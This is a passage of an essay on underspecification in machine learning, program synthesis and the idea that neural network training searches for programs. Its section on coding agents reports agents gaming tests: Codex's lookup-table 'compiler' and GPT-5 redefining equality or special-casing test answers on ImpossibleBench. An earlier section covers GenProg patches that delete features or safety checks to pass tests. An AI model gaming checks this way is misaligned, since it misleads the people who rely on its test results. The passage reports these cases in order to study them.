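D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training set-up is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. This causes problems when those models behave differently on other kinds of data.

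D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknown numbers: β, how many people a patient infects per day at the start of the epidemic, and D, how many days the patient stays infectious. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. If a patient infects 0.3 people a day for ten days, the growth rate is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If a patient infects 0.7 people a day for two days, it is 0.7 − 0.5, which is also 0.2. The two versions fit the first weeks equally well, but about 30% of the population is ill at the peak in the first and less than 5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found fits whose peaks differed by orders of magnitude. The fit that gradient descent returned depended on the starting value of D.

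They then tested the kinds of networks that companies were using. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number a computer uses to generate its random choices, such as the starting weights. The researchers also took BiT, a larger network already trained on another image collection, and finished training 30 copies on ImageNet with different seeds and starting weights for that stage. They then ran stress tests on all the copies, using inputs designed to check a particular behaviour. Some tests used distorted photographs, and another used ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

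| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies score almost the same on ordinary photographs. On pixelated ones, the spread between copies of ResNet-50 is more than twenty times as large, and a copy's score on ordinary photographs does not reliably predict its score on pixelated ones. For changes in brightness and for ObjectNet, the spread is only a few times the ordinary one. Even though their scores on ordinary photographs are nearly equal, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 16% of those photographs on average, and for 51% of the ObjectNet images.

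D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a more familiar failure, such as that of a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. The ink did help to predict cancer in the training data, so one would expect every retrained copy to rely on it. But with pixelated photographs, the training data do not determine the answer, so it depends on the seed.

The researchers saw the same pattern to varying degrees in other fields. Ten copies of a network that diagnoses eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera they hadn't trained on. For a skin-condition classifier, much of the variation between skin types could have been chance. The language results are clearer. A hundred versions of the language model BERT, trained to work out whom a pronoun refers to, were all between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. But on sentences designed to reveal stereotypes,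 their gender associations for occupations matched the real share of women in those jobs to different degrees, with correlations ranging from 0.26 to 0.51.

These networks are now old, but the effect still appears in newer work. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines something close to a formal specification, a proof that no change to an image below a given size will alter the network's answer. The success rate of such proofs varies widely with the seed, and choosing a copy with a lucky seed does not reliably solve the problem. For handwritten digits, the copies that did well on one set of images also did well on a second, with correlations of at least 96.6%, but for a data set called Mars Frost the correlation was as low as 31.1%.

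Seeds also complicate comparisons between models. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations of medical imaging to work out how much more evidence researchers need to call one model better than another when they account for variation between seeds. The developers of *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a Turkish language model with 151 million weights, found that changing the seed made as much difference as changing the training recipe. Fixing every seed doesn't entirely solve the problem. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites training runs that still diverged because of tiny variations in how the computer carried out its calculations.

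All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than frontier ones, which are too expensive to train fifty times. The size of the spread may differ in frontier models, but BiT shows that a larger network with more training data can still be underspecified.

The experiments also help separate two of the candidate causes, the incomplete criterion and the search. The fifty copies of ResNet-50 had the same data, loss and architecture, so the incomplete criterion explains why two copies that handled pixelation differently were both acceptable, but not why they differed. How each copy handled a pixelated photograph depended on where its search happened to end.

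### Ordinary software has gaps too

Very little ordinary software has a complete specification. Bursuc and colleagues note that programmers formally verify only a tiny fraction of it, because the proofs take much more work than the code, and Turner accepts that specifications are often vague. If gaps in the criterion for correctness made learned programs hard to predict, one might expect ordinary programs to be just as hard to predict.

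Specifications and training data both leave gaps, but a programmer fills the gaps in a specification. The Stanford Encyclopedia's specification for the call-blocking app requires updating the blacklist every n days but doesn't give n. A programmer has to type a number, and anybody with the code can look it up. An instruction to sort customers by surname doesn't specify which of two Smiths comes first. The insertion sort function in Python shifts an item only if `a[j] > x`, so the Smiths stay in their original order. With `>=`, they would change places. The programmer may never have thought about ties, but that one operator settles them all in the same way, and a colleague who wants the opposite order can change it.

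ResNet-50 has no such character for pixelated photographs. Its developers can add pixelated images to the training data, or test copies of the model on such images and reject those that do badly. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for whatever behaviour an application requires. Each of these measures in effect adds one clause to a specification, so together they cover only the gaps that somebody has thought of.

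A reader can see a choice in code without knowing the reason for it. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985, as the Stanford Encyclopedia recounts, that the programmers' shared understanding keeps a program going and matters more than its documentation or specification. When those programmers leave, the code is still readable, but much of that understanding may be lost. Hand-written code therefore has less of an advantage over a neural network when it is a huge old program written by hundreds of people than when it is ten lines of insertion sort.

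Still, the people who filled the gaps usually had some idea of what the program was for. A programmer given the careless instruction "return a list in ascending order" is unlikely to return an empty list, because it would be no use to the client. Gradient descent uses only the loss, and a loss computed from ten labelled rows is the same for all 64 functions that fit them.

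## What happens when a computer searches for readable code?

A program learned by gradient descent could surprise its developers because a search chose the procedure or because people can't read the result. Program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that meets a specification or a set of examples, also relies on search but returns ordinary code that people can read. The two methods are otherwise similar. *Can you train a neural network using an SMT solver?* (2018) describes synthesis as a machine learning problem in which the program's text replaces the weights and correctness replaces the loss. If synthesised programs still surprise people who can read every line, unreadable weights can't be the whole explanation.

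### Guess, check, add the failure

In *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis*, Solar-Lezama (2009) describes a method in which the programmer writes a sketch, a partial program that sets out the strategy, and a synthesiser fills in the details. Suppose a programmer remembers how insertion sort works but not the exact condition on its inner loop, and leaves two gaps:

```
while j >= ?? and a[j] ?? x:
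```

If the first gap can hold 0, 1 or 2 and the second can hold `<` or `>`, there are six candidates. The specification is the full two-clause one for sorting.

A procedure called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis can fill the gaps. The synthesiser proposes a candidate that works on every list collected so far, and at the start there are none. A verifier then looks for a list that the candidate fails to sort. Any such list joins the collection, and the synthesiser has to propose a candidate that handles it too. A run might go like this:

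| Round | First gap | Second gap | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | `<` | 1, 2 comes back as 2, 1 |
| 2 | 1 | `>` | 2, 1 comes back unchanged |
| 3 | 0 | `>` | no failing list |

The candidate in round 2 has the same bug as the mistyped `j > 0`, since `j >= 1` means the same thing for whole numbers. Two short lists are enough to eliminate all the wrong candidates.

The verifier's task is harder. According to course notes from the University of Washington, it has to cover every input and can't try them one at a time, so it needs some form of proof. The loop can also end without finding a program. If the first gap allowed only 1 or 2, the list 2, 1 would rule out every candidate, and the programmer would learn that the sketch was wrong. Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodik (2008) used the same kind of loop to complete sketches of concurrent programs, in which several strands of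 computation run at once.

In these cases, a person chose the strategy and the search filled in only the details, so there was little to surprise the developer. The search determines much more of the program when the user supplies neither a sketch nor a specification.

### Two rules that fit the same rows

*Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) studied Excel help forums and found that people mostly used examples to explain what they wanted. One user wanted to extract phone numbers from lines of mixed text. An expert supplied a program that took the 12 characters after the first `]`, which worked until the user reached a line with no bracket. The expert's next program found the first hyphen and took the three characters before it and the eight after, but it failed on a line containing the name GEDA-MARY. A third program, which looked for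 the pattern ???-???-????, satisfied the user.

A human expert thought of all three programs, and anyone could read them. The first two still went wrong, because several different programs fit the examples. So an incomplete criterion can cause unwelcome surprises even without an automatic search.

Gulwani's system, which became the FlashFill feature of Excel 2013, automates the expert's job of writing the program. It searches through programs written in a small language for cutting and joining text, and keeps track of all those it finds that fit the examples. One such program copies everything from the first number to the end of the line, which turns "O F TOMATO PASTE 6 OZ" into "6 OZ".

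Singh and Gulwani, in *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, discuss a column of addresses from which a user wants the city. Suppose the user fills in the first two rows of this table. Both rules fit them, and they disagree on the rest:

| Address | Third run of letters | Text between the commas |
|---|---|---|
| 243 Flyer Dr,Cambridge, MA 02145 | Cambridge | Cambridge |
| 64 128th St,Seattle, WA 98102 | Seattle | Seattle |
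| 512 Wir Ave,Los Angeles, CA 78911 | Los | Los Angeles |
| 560 Heal St,San Mateo, CA 94129 | San | San Mateo |

FlashFill finds more than ten million programs that fit the single example of turning "Roger" into "Mr. Roger". Some of them copy the "r" in "Mr." from the end of "Roger", so they would turn "Simon" into "Mn. Simon".

FlashFill therefore needs a ranking, an inductive bias that its developers set deliberately. Simple preferences conflict. Treating very short pieces of text as fixed gives the right answer for "Mr. Roger", but if the example turns "Mark Sipser" into "M.Sipser", the same preference turns "Louis Johnson" into "M.Johnson". Singh and Gulwani used gradient descent to learn how much weight to give each preference. On about 175 tasks, their ranking cut the average number of examples a user had to give from 4.17 to 1.48, and one example was enough for 74% of them.

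Gulwani's system can also show the user rows where the programs that fit the examples disagree. Finding such disagreements between neural networks takes far more work, and D'Amour and colleagues had to train fifty copies of a network to do it.

Readable code also lets people predict some errors before they happen. Chaudhuri's *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* describes a program, found by search, that detects when one laboratory mouse sniffs another. It reports a sniff if the mice are close together or if their accelerations are similar. Its accuracy is 0.87, compared with 0.89 for a neural network. A reader can tell from the rule alone that the program will probably wrongly report a sniff when two mice are asleep side by side.

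### A sorted list with nothing in it

FlashFill's language can do little except rearrange text. GenProg, a system for repairing software automatically, edits programs in the general-purpose language C. It takes a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails, and makes many variants by deleting, copying and moving the program's existing lines. The more tests a variant passes, the more new variants GenProg bases on it. The search ends when a variant passes every test. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each.

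Some of the fixes were odd. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only that the output was in order, which is the gap the textbooks warn about. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. *Automated Program Repair*, a set of University of Michigan lecture slides, lists other cases. GenProg fixed a security hole in a web server by removing the feature that receives data from visitors, which none of the five tests used. When another set of tests compared a program's output with a file of correct answers, GenProg's fix deleted the file and output nothing. One variant emailed the developers so often that Amazon, whose computers it was running on, warned them that they looked like spammers.

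Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked whether such cases were exceptions. They called a patch plausible if the repaired program gave the right output on every test input, and correct if it removed the fault. Of 414 patches that GenProg's developers had reported, 110 were plausible and 5 were correct. The correct patches fixed 2 of the 105 bugs.

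The other 304 patches passed because the tests checked less than they seemed to. For one program, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that it finished without reporting an error, and ignored its output. The tests for the language PHP were written in PHP, and GenProg's set-up ran them on the patched copy. If a patch made PHP crash, the test script could crash too, and the set-up recorded this as a pass.

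Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 only removed part of the program. Often a single test exercised the faulty feature, so disabling the feature eliminated the failure. Some patches deleted safety checks, and one of these reopened a hole that could let an attacker run code on the machine. Qi and colleagues then built a much simpler system, Kali, which can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

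In Qi and colleagues' experiments, better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches. They repaired the test scripts, added a test to expose each bad patch, and ran the searches again. GenProg produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests for those too, it produced none. The edits GenProg could make may not have included any correct patches. The search also had little to guide it, because most of the faulty programs failed only one test, so a variant either passed everything or scored no better than the original. However, the lecture slides report that a sixth test led to a good repair of the web server. A stricter criterion can stop a search from returning a bad program, but it can't ensure that the search space contains a good one.

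Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), who created GenProg, defend some of the deletions in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*. They accept that tests are only partial specifications, but argue that a repair can differ from the developer's own and still be good enough. One GenProg patch limited a program to 127 kinds of request, which made no practical difference because only 30 kinds exist. They add that in an emergency, disabling a rarely used feature may be better than leaving a severe security hole open. That is reasonable, though somebody has to know what the patch removed.

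Anyone could have found that out by reading the public patches. Several papers had discussed them, and one had tested how easily programmers could maintain the patched code, but Qi and colleagues found no earlier systematic check of whether the patches were correct. As with TimSort, being able to read the code helped only once somebody asked the right question about it.

### Falling creatures and weightless aircraft

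GenProg borrowed its method from digital evolution, where researchers had been telling similar stories for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of them from the people involved. In one, Karl Sims tried in 1994 to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. The search produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over instead of walking, and some somersaulted to travel further.

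Changing the score can replace one unwanted result with another. Another researcher, Krcah, wanted creatures that jumped, and first measured how high their centre of gravity rose. Some runs produced motionless towers. Krcah then measured the height reached by the block that had started lowest, and got creatures shaped like a pole with a heavy head, which toppled over and swung their feet into the air.

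In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved a controller to brake aircraft landing on a ship. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the computer could not store the number, which rolled over to zero, and the simulation scored the result as a very gentle landing. Binary search had a similar overflow bug, but hardly anyone triggered it by accident. A search that tries thousands of variants and keeps the high scorers is much more likely to hit such a fault, because the fault raises the score.

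Lehman and colleagues selected these stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the stories don't show how often such things happen. The researchers think a mismatch between the score and the intention is probably the most common cause of surprises in digital evolution.

### Coding agents and their tests

Coding agents, language models that write, run and revise software, now do a similar search with far more knowledge. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification and visible tests. The visible tests checked features one at a time, while hidden tests combined the same features as real users would, without adding requirements.

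One task was to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and returned the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. An outer search program compared the versions by their visible scores and selected the table.

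Such blatant cases were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping records couldn't use columns brought in by the code for joining tables. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores as reward hacking, their term for reward gaming. That seems too broad, since an agent may have tried to build the whole system and failed. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap for the database from 35 percentage points to 9, but widened it by 25 points for the C compiler.

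In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created a cleaner measure by altering tests to contradict the task description, for example by changing an expected answer from 2 to 3. A program could then pass only by violating the description. They told the models to follow the description and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, still passed 76% of the impossible tasks drawn from real software projects, but only 2.9% of those that were short, self-contained puzzles. Some programs recognised the altered test and returned its expected answer. Others counted how often the test had called them, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

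On puzzles with two contradictory tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. Hiding the tests brought the rate on the software projects close to zero, but the models then did worse on ordinary tasks. Nobody could have given GenProg stricter instructions, because it used only the test results. For a coding agent, the tests are only part of the criterion, and its training also affects how it responds to a request. Because that training produced an unreadable network, these experiments can't isolate search as well as GenProg does.

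Readable code does make cheating easier to catch. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language model acting as judge was very good at spotting unambiguous cheating by coding agents, and that hidden tests added little. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, language models caught 86–89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the larger software projects. So the advantage of readable code seems to shrink as the code gets longer and more complicated.

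### Strange code that was right

A search can also produce correct code that looks wrong. Massalin's 1987 paper *Superoptimizer* describes a program that tries every sequence of machine instructions up to a certain length to find the shortest one that computes a given function. Massalin called some of the results "startling" and wrote that they bore little resemblance to the original programs.

One of them computes the sign of a number, which is 1 for positive numbers, 0 for zero and −1 for negative ones. A programmer would normally compare the number with zero and jump to different instructions depending on the result. Massalin's search found four instructions with no comparisons or jumps. They use the carry flag, a single bit in which the processor notes that an addition or subtraction has overflowed. A handout from the University of Arizona traces them, with the number in d0 and the answer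 ending up in d1:

| Instruction | What it does | Positive | Zero | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `add d0,d0` | doubles the number, setting the carry if it was negative | carry 0 | carry 0 | carry 1 |
| `subx d1,d1` | subtracts d1 and the carry from d1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 0 | d1 = −1 |
| `negx d0` | sets the carry unless the number was zero | carry 1 | carry 0 | carry 1 |
| `addx d1,d1` | doubles d1 and adds the carry | d1 = 1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = −1 |

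To save time, Massalin's program tested candidates quickly instead of proving them correct. Cox (2008) notes in *Superoptimizer* that a sequence that passes might therefore be wrong, but a person can check it afterwards. Cox also gives a three-instruction version for 16-bit numbers, which has only 65,536 possible inputs, so a computer could easily try them all.

DeepMind's AlphaDev applied machine learning to the same kind of search in 2023 and found shorter routines for sorting three, four or five items. DeepMind compared the discovery to the 37th move of a 2016 Go game, which experts had taken for a mistake when its program AlphaGo played it. Justine (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, ran the published code on the list 3, 1, 2 and got 2, 1, 3. The result was out of order because the published code was only part of a sorting routine and relied on an earlier step that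 DeepMind hadn't mentioned.

With the earlier step restored, the routine works even though it lacks an instruction that programmers had always included. Given three items, A, B and C, the routine first orders B and C so that B is no larger than C. It then compares A with C and keeps the smaller as a candidate for the smallest item overall. The usual code copies this candidate into the place reserved for the smallest item, then compares it with B. AlphaDev's version leaves out the copy, which would matter only if the candidate were smaller than B. In that case the candidate must be A, because C is no smaller than B, and A is already in that place.

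The routine only compares and moves items, so only their relative order matters. Three items can be in 13 different orders, counting ties, so 13 short lists are enough to check the routine completely. A reader can therefore trust the result even if the missing instruction baffles them as much as GenProg's empty list.

But even this check covers only whether the output is sorted. DeepMind wanted faster sorting, but when Justine removed the special routines for short lists from a larger sorting program, the program ran about 7% faster on Justine's computer. That is one test on one machine, but it shows that code can pass a complete check of correctness without making sorting faster.

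GenProg's empty list, the lookup-table compiler and AlphaDev's missing instruction all surprised people who could read the code. Search can therefore produce surprises without unreadable weights, and whether they do harm depends largely on the quality of the check. Thirteen lists are enough to check a program that sorts three items. Nielsen's digit recogniser can't be checked in the same way because it has too many possible inputs and no full specification.

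## Does training a neural network amount to searching for a program?

FlashFill returns a rule that a person can read, while gradient descent returns a long list of numbers. In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Zach Furman (2026) hypothesizes that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, works because it too searches for simple programs that explain the data. If so, the numbers are a program written in an unfamiliar form, and a developer who trains a network gets an algorithm without a description of it.

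Furman says the idea is not new and mainly collects the evidence for it. In 2017 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, coined the name "Software 2.0" for code made of network weights that a computer finds by search. The mathematician Dan Murfet, posting as dmurfet, described training in much the same way in *Spaces of programs and synthesis* (2018), but pointed out that mathematicians had no proper theory of what a "space of programs" is. They still don't have one that covers real networks.

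### Small pieces that read few inputs

Furman uses "program" to mean a solution composed of simple pieces that each read only a few inputs. A logic gate in a chip reads two or three bits, for example, and a Turing machine reads one symbol at a time. A lookup table doesn't count, because it reads the whole input at once and returns a stored answer. This definition is narrower than the trivial one, under which every neural network is a program because a computer can run it.

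A lookup table can be vastly larger than a circuit that computes the same function. To compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd, for 100 bits, a lookup table would need 2^100 rows, or about 10^30, while a circuit needs only a chain of 99 gates that each compare two bits.

Furman compares a network's architecture to a chip made as a grid of general-purpose logic blocks, which an engineer later configures into a particular circuit. Every customer gets the same grid, and the program is in the configuration. Furman claims that training configures a network in a similar way, although gradient descent adjusts weights gradually and never lists candidate programs to test.

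### An ideal learner that no computer can run

Furman's standard of comparison is Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The ideal learner gives every possible program a starting weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. It discards programs that contradict the data so far and combines the predictions of the rest according to their weights. If only a 20-bit program and a 30-bit program remain and their predictions differ, the shorter one has 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight, so its prediction gets a probability of about 99.9%. A function's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length of the shortest program that computes it.

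*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) sets out a guarantee for weighted votes of this kind. On any sequence, the vote's total loss exceeds that of any single predictor in the pool by at most −log w, where w is that predictor's starting weight. With a weight of 2^(−30), the extra loss is at most 30 bits, however long the sequence is.

No computer can carry out the vote over all programs. Sterkenburg adapts an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that no computable substitute can learn every computable pattern. For any predictor that a computer can run, some program generates a sequence the predictor never learns. At each step, the program runs the predictor and outputs a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. Sterkenburg is critical of treating Solomonoff induction as the ideal that machine learning should approach.

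Furman accepts that the ideal is unattainable, and proposes only that gradient descent finds similar programs with less computation. Whether it does depends partly on what trained networks contain, which researchers have worked out completely for a few very small networks.

### Adding 100 and 50 on a circle

The clearest case is a network that does modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock face. With 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, 100 + 50 makes 150, which wraps round to 37. Researchers at OpenAI were training a network on a similar task with 97 numbers. It had memorised its training examples but was failing on everything else when a team member went on holiday and forgot to stop the run, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* By the time anybody looked, the network was getting the unseen sums right as well. The researchers named this late generalisation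 "grokking".

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what such a network does. They trained a one-layer transformer, a much smaller network of the same kind as today's language models, on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 50 comes after 49. It soon got every training pair right and most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

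The finished network places the numbers on circles. For a whole number k, called the frequency, it represents a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/113. When k is 1, the numbers go round the circle once in order, with 100 at 318.6° and 50 at 159.3°. The two angles add up to 477.9°, which is the same position as 117.9°, the angle for 37, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

To add the angles, the network multiplies and sums the cosines and sines according to two identities from school trigonometry:

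cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

It then compares the result with every possible answer c, which gets a score proportional to

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This equals 1 for the correct answer and less for all the others. In principle one frequency would be enough, but the margin would be tiny. The table gives scores for 100 + 50:

| Frequencies | 37 (correct) | 38 | 53 | 85 |
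|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.63 | −0.89 |
| k = 40 | 1 | −0.61 | −0.52 | 0.998 |
| k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, added up | 5 | −1.97 | 2.59 | 2.14 |

At k = 1, the wrong answer 38 almost ties with 37. At k = 40, 38 scores far lower, but 85 almost ties with 37. Combining several frequencies solves the problem, because a wrong answer that scores well on one usually scores badly on another. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on the five frequencies in the last row. If all five count equally, no wrong answer scores above 2.59.

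They confirmed this by removing parts of the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the loss much worse. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had been interfering slightly. A sum of cosines with these frequencies accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores.

They could also follow the method as it formed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400, the circles formed alongside the memorised answers, while performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. The network began to get the unseen pairs right only after the memorised answers faded. The likely cause is weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Both methods fit the training pairs, but the circles need smaller weights. Without weight decay or something like it, the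 network never generalised.

The search found a method that uses trigonometry, although the data contained only sums and their answers. The method is a good example of what Furman means by a program, which is a set of small steps that fit together and work on inputs that were not in the training data.

### Evidence from larger networks

Furman's other direct evidence comes from image recognition. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues traced the connections in InceptionV1, a network that labels photographs. A neuron that responds to cars takes input from neurons that respond to wheels, windows and car bodies, and those depend on detectors for simpler shapes and edges. The same edge detectors also help to recognise faces and buildings, much as many parts of an ordinary program can call the same routine.

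The rest of the case is indirect. In a 2017 experiment, an image classifier trained on randomly shuffled labels memorised them all, but the same network generalised well when trained on the correct labels. Furman's explanation is that a short program can match real photographs to their real labels, while matching them to random labels takes a program about as long as a lookup table. Furman also notes that networks with different architectures often develop similar internal representations, as one might expect if there are only a few good programs to find.

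These observations fit the hypothesis, but they also fit others. Any theory in which training favours simple or smooth functions would explain the shuffled-label results about as well, whether or not the network is built from program-like parts.

### The argument about the name

In the comments on Furman's essay, a reader with a PhD from a program synthesis lab objected to the term "program synthesis" in the title, because it has referred to practical methods like the one in FlashFill for about sixty years. The reader suggested "program induction", the usual machine learning term for the idea that learning means inferring programs. Furman preferred "synthesis" because gradient descent seems to construct a program gradually and couldn't try every possible program. The reader replied that trying every program is the first synthesis technique students learn.

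The reader is right about the word but turned out to disagree with little of the substance. At first the essay seemed to the reader to say only that programs are a fancy kind of curve, so fitting a curve and finding a program are the same thing. Furman answered that fitting a polynomial isn't a search for programs in any interesting sense, because the person who chose polynomials has already decided the form of the answer. The surprising claim is that gradient descent searches a vastly larger space and still finds something simple. The reader then wondered what else neural networks could be doing, and guessed that they find fairly simple solutions but not the simplest.

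Another commenter, Artemy, asked why Furman talks about programs at all. A lookup table for all 12,769 sums and the circle method compute the same function, so they do equally well on every input, and Artemy suggested that training may just favour simple functions. Furman replied that gradient descent acts on a particular set of weights rather than on an abstract function, and two networks that give identical answers can change in different ways under further training. The distinction between programs and functions seems worth keeping, since a developer who plans to retrain a network needs to know more than its current answers.

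Furman concedes a harder problem with the comparison to Solomonoff induction, which is that some short programs are almost impossible for gradient descent to find. Parity is one example. If the answer depends on k unknown bits out of n, training takes on the order of n^k steps, which is 125,000 for three bits out of 50 and about 10^17 for ten. Pseudorandom functions, which produce random-looking output from a short recipe, are another example. A training method that could learn them quickly would break much of modern cryptography. Solomonoff induction would give these programs more weight because they are short. Gradient descent also needs a path to the program along which the loss keeps falling, so length alone can't determine which programs it finds.

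### How language models subtract 68 from 226

The circle network learned one task and had little room for anything else. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for an algorithm for arithmetic in four general-purpose language models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3. They found instead a large collection of heuristics, rules that map a feature of the question straight to likely answers.

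One example is 226 − 68, which is 158. One neuron in the smaller Llama model becomes active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it makes the numbers in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. No single neuron has to identify the exact answer. If one neuron favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers that end in 8, and a third favours answers from 155 to 165, then 158 is the only number that all three favour.

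Nikankin and colleagues could account for the smaller Llama model's performance on a given operation with only about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, and they could assign 91% of those neurons to a recognisable type of heuristic. Disabling all the neurons of one type cut accuracy on the matching questions by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because the other heuristics still contributed to the answer. In Pythia, another of the models, disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. Across saved copies of Pythia from earlier in its training, the heuristics accumulated gradually, with no sign that they had replaced a different method.

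The heuristics also help explain the model's mistakes. The questions it got wrong matched more heuristic neurons than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

Newer work supports the same conclusion. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a small Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic. The last digit of each number was easy to recover from the model's internal activity, but the last digit of their sum was almost absent. Improving the representation of the sum's last digit didn't stop accuracy from collapsing on numbers with more digits than those in training. Longer numbers are a demanding test, though, because the model has to represent them as well as add them.

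This result is strong evidence that training doesn't always find the short, general algorithm, even for a task that schoolchildren do with one. But the heuristics are small pieces, many of which respond to one or two features of the question, and together they produce an answer, so they arguably still meet Furman's definition of a program. If so, the definition is loose enough to cover both the circle method and a collection of partial rules, which behave very differently on new inputs. Nikankin and colleagues also warn that they defined the types of heuristic themselves, and that their models process a number such as 226 as a single unit. A model that processes one digit at a time might have learned something closer to the school method. All four models are also much less capable than current ones.

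Some evidence suggests that language models also compute in more orderly ways. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites work on word problems in which models first form an abstract representation of the required operation, whatever the wording, and then calculate. The two findings are compatible, since a program can have clear stages and still be messy within each one.

### A chip that neuroscientists couldn't explain

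Few networks have been fully explained, as Furman admits, and most of the inside of a large model looks like a tangle. In reply, Furman draws on a 2017 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to the microprocessor of an early games machine. They disabled transistors one at a time to see which games stopped working, but learned very little about how the chip operates, even though it was certainly running programs. A single transistor took part in many unrelated jobs, so its role made no sense at that level. Furman thinks neurons may likewise be the wrong level for understanding networks.

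A later discovery gives this reply some support. Small networks also learn modular multiplication, but their weights had seemed to involve every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the method of analysis, which suited addition. On a clock with 7 numbers, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 (3² is 2, for example, and 3³ is 6). Multiplying 2 by 6 is therefore the same as adding the exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, and looking up 3⁵, which is 5. This is correct because 2 × 6 is 12, which wraps round to 5. When the researchers relabelled the numbers by their exponents, the weights formed a neat set of circles, and the network turned out to be adding exponents.

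In that case the structure was there and the tools were wrong, but the chip analogy can't show that this is usual. Jonas and Kording knew their chip ran programs because engineers had designed it to, and nobody has that assurance about a language model. The hypothesis also becomes hard to refute if every failure to find a program can be blamed on poor tools. It would be more convincing if it predicted which networks are orderly.

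### Does training prefer simple solutions?

Furman's hypothesis needs simplicity bias, an inductive bias towards simple functions. The networks that Mingard and colleagues trained on Boolean functions showed it, and the same researchers found that it exists before any training. They gave a network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function of seven inputs it computed. There are 2^128 such functions, so if all were equally likely, the same one would almost never appear twice. Simple functions came up again and again. The probability of a function f fell roughly exponentially with its complexity:

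P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

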